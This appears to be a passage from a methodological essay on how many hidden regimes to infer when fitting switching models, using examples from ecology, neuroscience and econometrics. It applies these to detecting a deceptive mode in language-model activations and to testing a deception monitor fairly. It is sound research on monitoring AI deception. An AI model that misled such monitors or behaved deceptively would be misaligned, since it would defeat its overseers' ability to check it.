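In the earlier example, a coin toss at each off-task sentence picks between two off-task regimes. If each of the three regimes has its own bell curve, this model gives every sequence exactly the same probability as a model with a single off-task regime whose emission distribution is an equal mixture of the two off-task bell curves. More data therefore can't settle which description is right. There are three regimes if each has to be a single bell curve, and two if a regime can be a mixture.

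*Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) describes this equivalence for models of animal movement, where the regimes stand for behaviors such as foraging and traveling. The paper also reports simulations with two regimes, each with a persistence of 0.9 in the basic version. Seven scenarios each added one feature that the fitted model ignored. Each scenario had 100 datasets of 5,000 observations, and each fit used 150 random starts. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which BIC and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL) chose more than two regimes.

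| Feature the fitted model ignored | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors in 0.5% of observations | 70 | 42 |
| Heavy tail in one regime | 100 | 74 |
| Switching probabilities that vary with time of day | 86 | 0 |
| Differences between individual animals | 21 | 4 |
| A typical length of stay in one regime | 100 | 0 |
| Switches that depend on the last two regimes | 98 | 8 |
| Slowly wandering averages within regimes | 95 | 0 |
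| None (correct model) | 0 | 0 |

ICL did well in most scenarios partly because the two regimes were easy to tell apart. It did much worse than BIC in two further simulations by Pohle and colleagues, where the regimes overlapped.

### Heavy tails and curved rules

Suppose a network has no modes, and a number measured for each sentence follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. A mixture of two normal distributions with the same center and variances of about 1.2 and 6.8 raises the log-likelihood by about 0.05 per sentence compared with a single normal distribution. From about 200 sentences on, a two-regime hidden Markov model therefore has a better BIC than a single normal distribution, and a researcher might call its regimes "calm" and "volatile".

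If the sentences are independent, the rows of the fitted transition matrix will be nearly equal, which is a warning sign that the regimes are false. But in real activations, topics carry over from one sentence to the next, and this can make false regimes persist. Skewed data also cause false regimes. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran warned in 2003 that skewed measurements from a single population can look like several groups of people.

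A single curved rule can also look like several linear ones. Let one coordinate of the activation take values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let a second coordinate at the next sentence equal the square of the first, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A straight line fits this parabola badly. With $K$ lines, each covering an equal part of the range, the lines miss the curve by a mean squared error of

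$$\frac{1}{180}\left(\frac{2}{K}\right)^4.$$

Doubling the number of lines makes this error 16 times smaller, so the benefit of each extra line shrinks quickly:

| Number of lines | Gain in log-likelihood per sentence from the last line added |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.004 |

The data come from one rule, but someone looking for the point where the gains level off would probably choose three or four regimes. Minimizing BIC, with four parameters counted for each extra line, would give four regimes with 1,000 sentences, six with 10,000 and about 15 with a million. If the first coordinate changes slowly from sentence to sentence, these false regimes will also persist across sentences.

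These figures assume that the first coordinate determines which line applies, as recurrent switching allows. A model with fixed switching probabilities would gain less because it has to infer the line from the data.

### Drift and pooled data

Suppose a coordinate rises steadily from 0 to 4 over a 50-sentence answer, with some noise around the trend. A four-regime model will tend to divide the answer into four stages of about 12 sentences each, with averages near 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The regime stays the same in 46 of the 49 steps between sentences, so the persistence is about 0.94. Because a steady trend can produce persistence this high, high persistence is not evidence of distinct stages.

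Regimes that nearly always appear in the same order and never return may be false ones, created by drift that depends on the sentence's position in the answer. Adding that position to the model as a predictor should make them disappear. But drift that depends on something else, such as how much of the problem the network has solved, can speed up, stall or reverse. The false regimes would then appear at different positions in different answers, and some would recur.

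Pooling data from different sources creates regimes in a simpler way. If activations average 0 on algebra problems and 3 on geometry problems, a two-regime model will separate the problems by subject, and the regime will rarely change within an answer. If the network also has two real modes on each kind of problem, the model may need four regimes to fit the pooled data. Pooling activations from several networks can have the same effect, even after a researcher has put them into common coordinates.

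Counting how often each regime occurs in each source would reveal this. The researcher could also subtract each source's average before fitting. Subtracting each answer's average would remove more of the unwanted differences, but also most of the trace of a deceptive mode that lasts for a whole answer.

### Why the number keeps growing

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove a general result for mixture models. They consider a Bayesian who puts a prior on the number of components $k$ and updates it with $N$ independent observations $X_1,\dots,X_N$. If the true distribution is not a finite mixture from the assumed family, then under mild conditions

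$$P(k \mid X_1,\dots,X_N) \to 0 \quad \text{for every finite } k,$$

with probability one as $N$ grows. So the posterior eventually rejects the true number of components, along with every other fixed number. The misspecification can be arbitrarily small.

The theorem has two main conditions. Finite mixtures from the assumed family must be able to approximate the true distribution as closely as we like, and the prior must give positive probability to mixtures that close. The family must also be well behaved:

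- Small changes in a component's parameters lead to small changes in its distribution.
- Finite mixtures are identifiable.
- If a component's parameters run off toward the edge of their range, its distribution becomes either endlessly flat or endlessly concentrated.

Normal distributions with free means and covariance matrices meet the second condition in any number of dimensions.

In the proof, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution as data accumulate. Mixtures with at most $k$ components can't come arbitrarily close to that distribution, so their total posterior probability must go to zero. The parabola example works similarly. Using too few lines lowers the log-likelihood by a fixed amount per sentence, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of sentences, while BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

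An upper limit on $k$ doesn't help, because Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit. In their simulations, the inferred number of components kept rising with more data, up to 10,000 observations, when the data came from one or two Laplace distributions. It rose even when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest came from a mixture of two normal distributions.

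The same pattern appeared in two gene-expression datasets, one with 3,008 mouse brain cells and 558 measurements per cell, the other with 203 human lung tissue samples and 1,543 measurements per sample. The posterior favored the known number of groups on small subsets, such as 100 of the mouse cells, but moved to higher numbers on larger subsets, so the correct answer at 100 cells depended on the sample size.

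The theorem covers independent observations, so it doesn't apply directly to hidden Markov models. For those, *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) makes the weaker point that, with enough data, a misspecified fit should approach the model in its family that is closest to the truth, and that model may have the wrong number of regimes. The number of regimes that predicts best may also rise with more data.

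### Can a wrong model still give a useful number?

One response is to stop counting small misfits as information. In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a "coarsened" posterior, which requires only that the data lie close to what the model would produce. In a common approximation, the researcher raises the likelihood to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, 40,000 sentences count as about 976, and no amount of data counts as more than 1,000. This would keep the parabola at about four lines. The number of lines stops growing as data are added, but it now depends on $\alpha$, which expresses how wrong the researcher thinks the model is.

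Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how much the problem matters at realistic sample sizes. In simulations and gene-expression data, they found that a wrong component shape can lead to far too many clusters, but the results often remain interpretable. For example, a researcher who inspects two fitted regimes that are halves of one heavy-tailed group may well notice this and merge them. Cai and colleagues also accept that the posterior can be useful for a finite sample if the researcher accounts for how it changes with the amount of data.

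Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can reliably find a sensible number of regimes in real data. They recommend choosing the number based on the study's purpose, knowledge of the subject, and checks of the model's fit. A forecaster of stock returns can use a three-regime model without believing that markets have exactly three states. Likewise, six lines may predict the next activation on the parabola well, but this doesn't show that the network has six modes.

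### Why autocorrelation can't decide

The most common summary of how activations change over time is the autocovariance, the covariance between values $h$ sentences apart. It can be exactly the same for a network that switches between regimes and one that changes gradually, so it can't always distinguish them.

Let two equally common regimes have means of 0 and 2 and a persistence of 0.9, and add independent noise with variance 1 to each observation. Since $\lambda = 0.9 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$, the autocovariance for $h \geq 1$ is

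$$\pi_1\pi_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2\lambda^h = 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.8^h = 0.8^h.$$

Now replace the regimes with a continuous quantity $u_t$ that fades gradually and receives a small normal shock at every sentence:

$$y_t = 1 + u_t + e_t, \qquad u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.36).$$

The variance of $u_t$ is $0.36/(1-0.64) = 1$, and its autocovariance at lag $h$ is $0.8^h$. With the same noise $e_t$ as before, both models have a mean of 1, a variance of 2 and identical autocovariances. They therefore have the same power spectrum and the same best linear forecast, so a smooth or slow decay in the autocorrelation isn't evidence for or against regimes.

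The two models differ in other ways, such as kurtosis (the fourth moment about the mean divided by the squared variance). In the switching model, values cluster around two centers, so their kurtosis is 2.5, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. But noise with heavier tails could raise the kurtosis to 3.

The squared deviations from the mean give a more robust test. In the switching model, the regime means are always exactly 1 away from the overall mean, so a large squared deviation can only come from the noise. It says nothing about the next sentence, and the squared deviations are uncorrelated. In the continuous model, $u_t$ can be far from zero for several sentences in a row, and the correlation between neighboring squared deviations is

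$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 0.16.$$

A few hundred sentences would be enough to see this difference. The test works for any independent, zero-mean noise in the switching model, but it requires the regimes to be equally common and have equal noise variances. If one regime is rarer, the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean is generally nonzero, whereas it is zero in the continuous normal model.

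A continuous process can imitate regimes much better if it isn't Gaussian. One example is a ball that spends most of its time at the bottom of one of two valleys and occasionally rolls across to the other. If it crosses in much less time than a sentence takes, observations taken once per sentence will look almost exactly like switching between regimes.

### Steps or ramps in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar question for years. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports their overall direction with an eye movement. Averaged over trials, the firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) rises or falls gradually while the monkey decides. This looks like the accumulation of evidence, but the average would also change gradually if each neuron jumped from one rate to another at a different moment in every trial.

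*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) fitted both explanations to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In the stepping model, the firing rate jumps once, up or down. In the ramping model, it follows a random walk with a trend until it reaches an upper bound. The stepping model fitted better for 31 neurons. It explained 40% of the variation in the variance of the responses, while the ramping model did worse than a constant. The direction of the inferred steps also predicted the monkey's choices better than spike counts did, although the model was fitted without the choices.

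When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials at the inferred steps, the average rate was flat before and after a sharp jump. They acknowledged that this did not rule out ramps. A fitted step marks where the data look most like a jump, so aligning noisy ramps at their fitted steps can also produce a jump in the average. Plots of average activations around an inferred regime switch can mislead for the same reason.

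Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was unfair because it let steps happen at any time but made ramps start at a fixed time, even though the monkeys probably decided within a fraction of each trial. A short ramp with a variable start would look like a step and could explain why steps predicted choices so well. They also cited experiments that presented evidence as a series of shapes. LIP neurons changed their firing rates by graded amounts after each shape, including late ones, which a single step can't explain. In their *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer and colleagues answered that much of this criticism concerned claims they had not made.

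The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so a falling rate continued toward zero, whereas real neurons usually kept firing at a low rate. In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) simulated data from the ramping model, and with one exception the comparison correctly favored ramps. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favored steps, even though every trial still came from a ramp.

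The recorded neurons were consistent with this explanation. Ramps fitted better for five of the nine neurons whose low rate was under 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31.

*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) gave the ramping model a nonzero baseline and a curved relation between the hidden state and the firing rate. The ramping model then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of these neurons, the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from steps.

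Recording many neurons at once provided better evidence. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time and combined their activity into a single signal. On individual trials, the signal wandered gradually and helped predict the choice and the reaction time. Its variance and autocorrelation closely matched those of a random walk.

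That last match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a signal that jumps can have the same covariance as a random walk. Suppose a signal starts at zero and jumps once, to 1 or −1 with equal probability, at a time chosen uniformly at random during the trial. The covariance between its values at two moments is the probability that it has jumped by the earlier moment, which grows in proportion to the time elapsed by then. The same is true of a random walk. The gradual wandering on single trials is better evidence against steps in the combined signal, but individual neurons could still step at different times and add up to a smooth total. Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility in 2015.

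Other data have been just as hard to classify. A study of dopamine signals, *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, found that about half of single trials looked more like ramps and half more like steps, and relied on other evidence to argue for ramps. Simulations for *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* help explain why. With about 40 trials from one neuron, a comparison identified the true model only 68% of the time under ideal conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. As the ramps became noisier, the comparison increasingly mistook them for steps, but it still recognized true steps.

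### Testing regimes against a single rule

The LIP dispute suggests that researchers should test whether a model without switching can reproduce their regimes. They would fit the best one-regime model they can, such as a small neural network that predicts the next compressed activation from the current one and the sentence's position. They would use it to simulate answers of the same lengths as the real ones, and run the whole analysis on the simulated answers, including the choice of $K$. If the simulated data produce about as many regimes, with similar persistence, the number and persistence of the real regimes are not evidence of switching.

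A test for regimes needs a realistic one-regime model as its comparison. The comparison in Zylberberg and Shadlen's example failed because the original ramping model could not produce a common feature of the data. A researcher should therefore first check that the one-regime model reproduces the tails, skewness, autocorrelation and average drift of the real activations. Normally distributed noise would make it too easy for the test to favor multiple regimes. Drawing the noise from the one-regime model's prediction errors would preserve their tails and skewness.

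Simulating from the fitted switching model is also useful because it shows how often the analysis detects real regimes. If the analysis can't distinguish data simulated with regimes from data simulated without them, its result on the real data is little evidence of whether regimes exist.

A second check is to compare how well different models predict answers that played no part in the fitting. The switching model should compete with at least three alternatives:

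- a single nonlinear rule,
- a model with a continuous hidden state, like $u_t$ above,
- a single rule whose noise is a mixture of several normal distributions, drawn afresh for each sentence.

The last alternative allows the same noise shapes as the switching model but has no memory of a regime. If the switching model predicts no better, its regimes may describe only the shape of the noise. The comparison should use the probability each model assigns to the next activation, because average prediction error would miss differences in spread and clumping.

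Many analyses use a weaker check, which is to shuffle the order of the sentences. If the regimes persist in the real data but not in the shuffled data, sentence order matters. But shuffling also destroys smooth drift and gradual fading, so the result can't favor one explanation over the others. A more selective shuffle would swap sentences between answers while keeping each at its original position. This preserves the average drift but breaks the continuity within each answer. Regimes that survive this shuffle probably come from the drift. If they don't survive, both regime switching and a continuous process like $u_t$ remain possible.

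Finally, a researcher can repeat the analysis on a quarter, half and all of the answers. If the number of regimes keeps rising, the larger samples may have revealed rare regimes, but Cai and colleagues' theorem also predicts this rise when the model is wrong. Looking at the new regimes can help to distinguish the two explanations. If each one splits an old regime into neighboring pieces, the model is probably approximating a shape or a curve.

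## What econometrics learned from regime-switching models

Economists have been fitting regime-switching models to US economic output for more than 35 years, and they have re-estimated the best-known one with revised data, longer samples and better tests. Its regimes matched an independent record of recessions, but the statistical evidence for them turned out to be weaker than the match suggested.

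### Hamilton's model of recessions

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modeled the quarterly growth of real gross national product (GNP), a measure of total output adjusted for inflation. The model has two regimes:

$$y_t = \mu_{s_t} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \phi_1 u_{t-1} + \phi_2 u_{t-2} + \phi_3 u_{t-3} + \phi_4 u_{t-4} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Only the average growth rate $\mu$ depends on the regime. The four lag coefficients and the variance of the shocks are the same in both regimes.

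In a model fitted to data from 1952 to 1984, output shrank by an average of 0.36% per quarter in one regime and grew by an average of 1.16% in the other. The shrinking regime had a 0.755 probability of continuing into the next quarter and lasted about four quarters on average. The growing regime had a 0.905 probability of continuing and lasted about ten and a half. The shocks had a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points, and the autoregressive coefficients at lags one to four were 0.014, −0.059, −0.247 and −0.213.

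The first two lag coefficients in Hamilton's model are close to zero, although ordinary one-regime models of GNP growth find a clearly positive first lag. Boldin (1996) explains in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach* that the regimes account for most of the short-term persistence. The same trade-off between regimes and lags arises with activations when topics carry over from one sentence to the next.

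Hamilton concluded that a typical recession goes with a permanent 3% drop in GNP. His estimates give $\lambda = 0.755 + 0.905 - 1 = 0.66$, so being in the shrinking regime now lowers expected growth $h$ quarters ahead by $1.52 \times 0.66^h$ percentage points. Over all future quarters, these reductions sum to $1.52 \times 0.66/0.34 \approx 2.95$ percentage points, close to Hamilton's figure.

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when American recessions begin and end. Hamilton's model doesn't use the committee's dates, but its estimated probabilities that the economy was in the shrinking regime closely tracked them. Hamilton proposed that the model could provide an "objective criterion" for recessions. The match with the NBER's dates probably did more to persuade economists than any test of two regimes against one, since no valid test existed in 1989.

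### Better fits without recessions

Boldin re-estimated the model with revised GNP data for the same years and found three local maxima of the likelihood:

| Solution | Growth in regime 1 (% per quarter) | Growth in regime 2 (% per quarter) | Persistence of regime 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Hamilton's | −0.31 | 1.14 | 0.75 | −177.73 |
| Second | −1.57 | 0.85 | 0.21 | −175.61 |
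| Third | −2.09 | 0.81 | 0.00 | −175.56 |

The solution that looks like the business cycle fits worst. All three solutions have the same number of parameters, so BIC would select the third, under which the data are about nine times as probable as under the first. But regime 1 in that solution never lasts more than one quarter. When Boldin extended the sample to 1994, a nearly identical solution assigned only three quarters to regime 1, all with unusually large drops in output.

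Adding two years of data, up to 1986, made the solution close to Hamilton's disappear, while the other two survived. But with parameters estimated on data up to 1984, it was the only one of the three to identify the mild recession of 1990–1991. This is better evidence for that solution than its match with earlier recessions, because its parameters could not have been fitted to a recession that came after the data.

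Making the model more flexible didn't help. When Boldin let the variance and lag coefficients differ between regimes, there were more local maxima, and in some solutions one regime fitted a handful of quarters almost perfectly. One flexible model fitted better than several others, but its regimes did not resemble the business cycle.

Boldin preferred a model with three regimes: recession (−0.48% per quarter), rapid recovery (1.70%) and normal expansion (0.66%). These growth rates stayed similar across sample periods. However, the model requires the regimes to follow a fixed order and each to last more than one quarter. Another solution, with implausibly small variances, also had a higher likelihood. Boldin describes the work as a search for plausible business-cycle patterns and says its success should not be surprising.

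The NBER dates thus played a part in the selection, which makes them weaker as independent confirmation. The same would happen if a researcher fitted a model to activations twenty times, each from a random start, and kept the fit whose regimes best matched a set of deceptive answers. The researcher would then need to check the match on answers that weren't used to choose the fit.

### Longer samples and other tests

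Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour applied several tests of one regime against two to GNP growth, using samples that start in 1951 and end in 1984, 2010 or 2024. They considered two versions of the two-regime model, one in which only the mean switches, as in Hamilton's model, and one in which the variance switches too. The table gives the p-values.

| Test | Mean, to 1984 | Mean, to 2010 | Mean, to 2024 | Mean and variance, to 1984 | Mean and variance, to 2010 | Mean and variance, to 2024 |
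|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, local Monte Carlo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio, maximized Monte Carlo | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, supTS | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, expTS | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hansen | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
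| Moments, local, minimum | – | – | – | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moments, local, product | – | – | – | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moments, maximized, minimum | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moments, maximized, product | – | – | – | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Dufour and Luger's moment tests check the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the one-regime model's errors. They combine the four p-values by taking either the smallest or the product.

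None of the tests rejects the simpler single-regime model on the data to 1984, which is essentially the sample that made Hamilton's model famous. There may still have been a second regime, since 135 quarters may be too few to detect one.

On the longer samples, when only the mean is allowed to switch, the two likelihood ratio tests reject a single regime and the other three tests do not. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour put more trust in the likelihood ratio tests, which had more power in their simulations. But the models are hard to fit, even in these tests. For the sample to 2010, the two tests give likelihood ratios of 15.72 and 20.82 for the same data and models, presumably because their searches stopped at different maxima.

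If the model lets the variance switch too, every test rejects a single regime on both longer samples. But these samples include the Great Moderation, a decline in the volatility of output that began in the mid-1980s, and the longest also includes the COVID pandemic. The second regime could therefore be a volatile era or a few extreme quarters, so rejecting a single regime on data to 2024 does not confirm that Hamilton's recessions are a separate regime.

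Hamilton (2005), in *What's Real About the Business Cycle?*, used unemployment to argue that the business cycle is real. Unemployment rises faster than it falls, and a linear model with a constant error variance can't reproduce the recurring cycle. Watson (2005), in *Commentary*, agreed that the cycle is real in the sense that unemployment behaves significantly differently in recessions and expansions. This evidence doesn't show how much of the change in other economic data comes from changing variances.

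### Changing rules or changing shocks?

Many economists believe that American monetary policy improved greatly after the 1970s and that this ended the high inflation of that decade. Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, tested this idea with monthly data from 1959 to 2003 on six variables, including interest rates, prices and unemployment. They compared a model in which only the variances of the shocks could switch with models in which the rule for setting interest rates, the equations for the private sector, or all the equations could switch too.

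They ranked the models by marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. This measure automatically penalizes unnecessary parameters. The best model had nine regimes that differed only in the variances of the shocks. Its log marginal likelihood was 546 higher than that of a model with one regime and 64 higher than that of the best model with a switching policy rule. Differences of ten or more imply extreme odds in favor of the model with the higher value.

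With two, three or four regimes, however, the model with a switching policy rule scored higher, by 38, 12 and 13 respectively. A researcher who had stopped at four regimes would have concluded that the policy rule changed. So the choice of $K$ can affect the interpretation of the regimes.

Some of the nine regimes clearly matched historical events. One coincided with the Federal Reserve's experiment with targeting bank reserves around 1980, when policy shocks were almost 13 times as large as in the baseline regime. Another appeared only in September and October 2001. In both cases the estimated equations stayed the same, and only the sizes of the shocks changed.

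The model with a switching policy rule had three main regimes, which Sims and Zha named after the Federal Reserve chairmen Greenspan, Burns and Volcker. The names fit loosely, because the "Greenspan" regime also covered most of the 1960s, decades before Greenspan took office, and was about as common under Burns as the "Burns" regime was.

The differences between these regimes also explained little of the path of inflation. When Sims and Zha simulated 1961–1987 with the "Greenspan" rule in force throughout, inflation rose and fell almost exactly as it had in reality. A rule that responded twice as strongly to inflation did produce much lower inflation, so the model could show an effect of policy.

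Sims and Zha also warn that ignoring changes in variance can strongly bias tests toward finding changes in coefficients. Suppose one coordinate of a network's activation has the same mean in each of 100 sentences, but its standard deviation is 4 in 25 of them and 1 in the other 75. A standard test that assumes equal variances uses a standard error of 0.50 for the difference between the two groups' means. The correct standard error is 0.81, so at the 5% level the test wrongly finds a difference about 22% of the time.

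In the model used by Harrasse and colleagues, the dynamics $A_k$, offset $b_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ all switch together. Two regimes might differ only in $\Sigma_k$, meaning that some sentences are less predictable than others while the network follows the same rule. A researcher could check this by fitting versions in which only one of the three can switch and comparing them over a range of $K$.

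### Rare switches and long memory

In a two-regime model with fixed dynamics and $\lambda = 0.8$, the regimes' contribution to the autocorrelation shrinks by a factor of about 500 million between lags 10 and 100. In some economic series, correlations fall much more slowly, a property economists call long memory. These correlations are roughly proportional to $h^{2d-1}$ at lag $h$, with $d$ between 0 and 0.5. With $d = 0.3$, they fall only by a factor of 2.5 over the same range.

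Diebold and Inoue (1999) showed in *Long Memory and Structural Change* that rare regime switches are easy to confuse with long memory. A series that switches only a few times spends long stretches above or below its overall mean, and the sample ends before its correlations die out. They simulated 10,000 series for each setting from a model with two regime means and no long memory, then tested each series for long memory at the 5% level. The table gives the percentage of series in which the test found long memory.

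| Persistence of both regimes | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 42 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 38 | 98 | 99.7 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 63 | 99 |

The test isn't reliable in short samples, where it detects long memory in about one series in six even when there are almost no switches. But when switches are rare, the error gets worse as the sample grows over this range. With a persistence of 0.95, 5,000 observations contain enough switches to correct most of the mistakes. The same would eventually happen at 0.99, but only with far more than 5,000 observations.

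Conversely, methods that look for breaks often find them in series that have only long memory. Diebold and Inoue doubt that it makes sense in such cases to call one description true and the other spurious, and consider them "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon." The long-memory description may also be more useful for forecasting. Diebold and Inoue cite Clements and Krolzig, who found that ordinary autoregressions often forecast better than switching models in finite samples, even when the data came from a switching model. So if a sample contains few switches, a switching model's failure to forecast better is only weak evidence against regimes.

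The choice of label matters a great deal for detecting a deceptive mode, though it may not matter for forecasting the next activation. If the influence of earlier text fades slowly, there is no moment when the network switches from honest to deceptive.

### Are recessions hidden states or a dating rule?

Harding and Pagan (2003), in *A comparison of two business cycle dating methods*, questioned whether economists needed hidden regimes to date recessions. They worked out which dating rules the switching models imply and compared them with a simple algorithm that finds turning points in output and closely approximates the NBER's dates. They saw little advantage in the switching models, whose dates depend on the model being valid. The algorithm works in a wider range of circumstances.

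Hamilton objected that Harding and Pagan's method "leaves vague and intuitive exactly what this algorithm is intended to measure." In his view, a recession is a condition of the economy, and falling output is evidence of it. Harding and Pagan replied in *Rejoinder to James Hamilton* (2003) that this was not vague, because people generally use "recession" to mean a decline in economic activity that lasts for some time, and a rule that looks for two quarters of falling output finds such declines.

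The two sides were partly answering different questions. Applying a rule will turn up recessions in almost any series, including one without regimes. Suppose growth in each quarter is an independent draw from a single bell curve with a mean of 0.8% and a standard deviation of 1%, roughly the American figures. Output then falls in 21% of quarters, and a decline of at least two quarters begins about once every seven years. That is not far from the actual frequency. Watson counts ten recessions between the late 1940s and 2005. The recessions in the simulated economy are real declines, but no hidden state causes them, and knowing that one has begun doesn't help predict the next quarter.

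Harding and Pagan are right that their method needs fewer assumptions, but it also supports fewer conclusions. A model with hidden regimes makes predictions that can turn out to be false, whereas a rule can only be more or less useful. A rule can also be a poor substitute for the judgment it is supposed to imitate. Dueker (2007), in *Comment on Harding and Pagan 'The econometric analysis of some constructed binary time series'*, found that the two-quarter rule describes the NBER's decisions poorly when applied to the data available at the time.

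Activation researchers face the same choice. They could define an off-task episode as three consecutive sentences that don't mention the problem, and count such episodes without a switching model. If counting is enough, they don't need the uniqueness theorems or a choice of $K$. They need a hidden regime only if they claim that the network works differently during those episodes.

### Dating recessions as they happen

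Recessions are much easier to recognize afterwards. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, points out that dating them automatically in real time is harder than many academics might expect, partly because statistical agencies revise their data and economic relationships change. Using filtered probabilities therefore doesn't make a test fair if the parameters were estimated from the full sample or the data include later revisions. Chauvet and Hamilton's *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* reconstructs what their method would have concluded at each date, with parameters estimated only from the data available then. Hamilton also recommends a stricter test: researchers should publish their predictions as events unfold and stake their reputations on them.

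Even the official dates are open to dispute. The NBER dated the start of the 2001 recession to March 2001, but Chauvet and Hamilton's estimate was September 2000. Mankiw (2006), in *Business Cycle Dating*, cited that estimate to defend his earlier claim that the recession began in late 2000. He argued that data revisions after the committee's decision had made the March date look wrong. When a model doesn't match an outside record, the error can therefore be in either one.

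Recorded activations don't change after the fact, but a researcher can still use hindsight by accident. If the encoder, the parameters or the number of regimes were chosen using the test answers, the filtered probabilities will look more accurate than they should. In a fair test of a deception monitor, the researcher would fix all three in advance and run the filter on new answers, one sentence at a time.

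### What economists could not do

Hamilton's estimates rest on 131 quarters and seven official recessions. About 37 of those quarters belonged to the shrinking regime, by the model's estimates. Even if the regimes had been directly observable, the estimated 0.755 probability of staying in the shrinking regime from one quarter to the next would have a standard error of about 0.07, so the regime's average length could plausibly be about three to six quarters.

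A language model can produce thousands of new answers to the same prompts, which removes much of this uncertainty and makes unstable results easier to explain. When Hamilton's solution disappeared in data running to 1986, economists couldn't tell whether the economy had changed or the solution had been an accident of the sample. With a language model, a researcher can keep the weights and prompts fixed and sample again. If a regime then disappears, the cause must be chance or the fitting procedure, because the network has not changed.

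More data makes a test of one regime against two more likely to reject the one-regime model merely because that model is slightly wrong. Pooling answers also can't show how a regime behaves over a stretch longer than a single answer. If answers have 50 sentences and a regime typically lasts 500, most answers will contain no switch, and the regimes will be hard to tell apart from stable differences between answers.

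Economists also had less freedom in choosing what to model. GNP was a standard statistic long before anyone fitted regimes to it, whereas a researcher studying activations chooses the layer, the tokens and the compression, and can keep changing them until the regimes look plausible. Economists could also compare their regimes with a record of recessions that a committee had compiled without using the regime-switching model. No comparable record exists of when a language model is being deceptive, so researchers have to create one through experiments.

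## Networks trained or tested on data with known hidden states

In the simplest experiments, researchers choose the hidden states by writing a small hidden Markov model. They generate text from it, then either train a network on the text or put the text in a pretrained network's prompt. They can then compare the network's activations with the state that produced each token. In most of these experiments, the activations carry information about the hidden states, but as graded values rather than a few separate clusters.

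### What a good predictor has to store

Take the yes/no example again, with two regimes, "yes" rates of 0.8 and 0.3, and a persistence of 0.9. A network that predicts the next answer can't see the regime. The best it can do is store the probability of each regime and update it after every answer. Suppose regime 1 has a probability of 0.5 and the answer is "yes". By Bayes' rule, the probability that regime 1 produced it is

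$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.727.$$

The regime may switch before the next answer, so the probability that regime 1 produces that answer is $0.9 \times 0.727 + 0.1 \times 0.273 = 0.682$. The best forecast of another "yes" is then 0.641.

Researchers call this stored distribution a belief state, although the term implies nothing about whether networks have beliefs. In general, let the row vector $\eta$ hold the probabilities of the states, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. The update is

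$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

The source has two states, but the belief about which one it is in can take many values. Starting from 0.5, the probability of regime 1 is 0.78 after yes-yes, 0.40 after yes-no, 0.51 after no-yes and 0.18 after no-no. With longer histories, the possible values come arbitrarily close to every number between 0.13 and 0.85, but they never reach 0 or 1.

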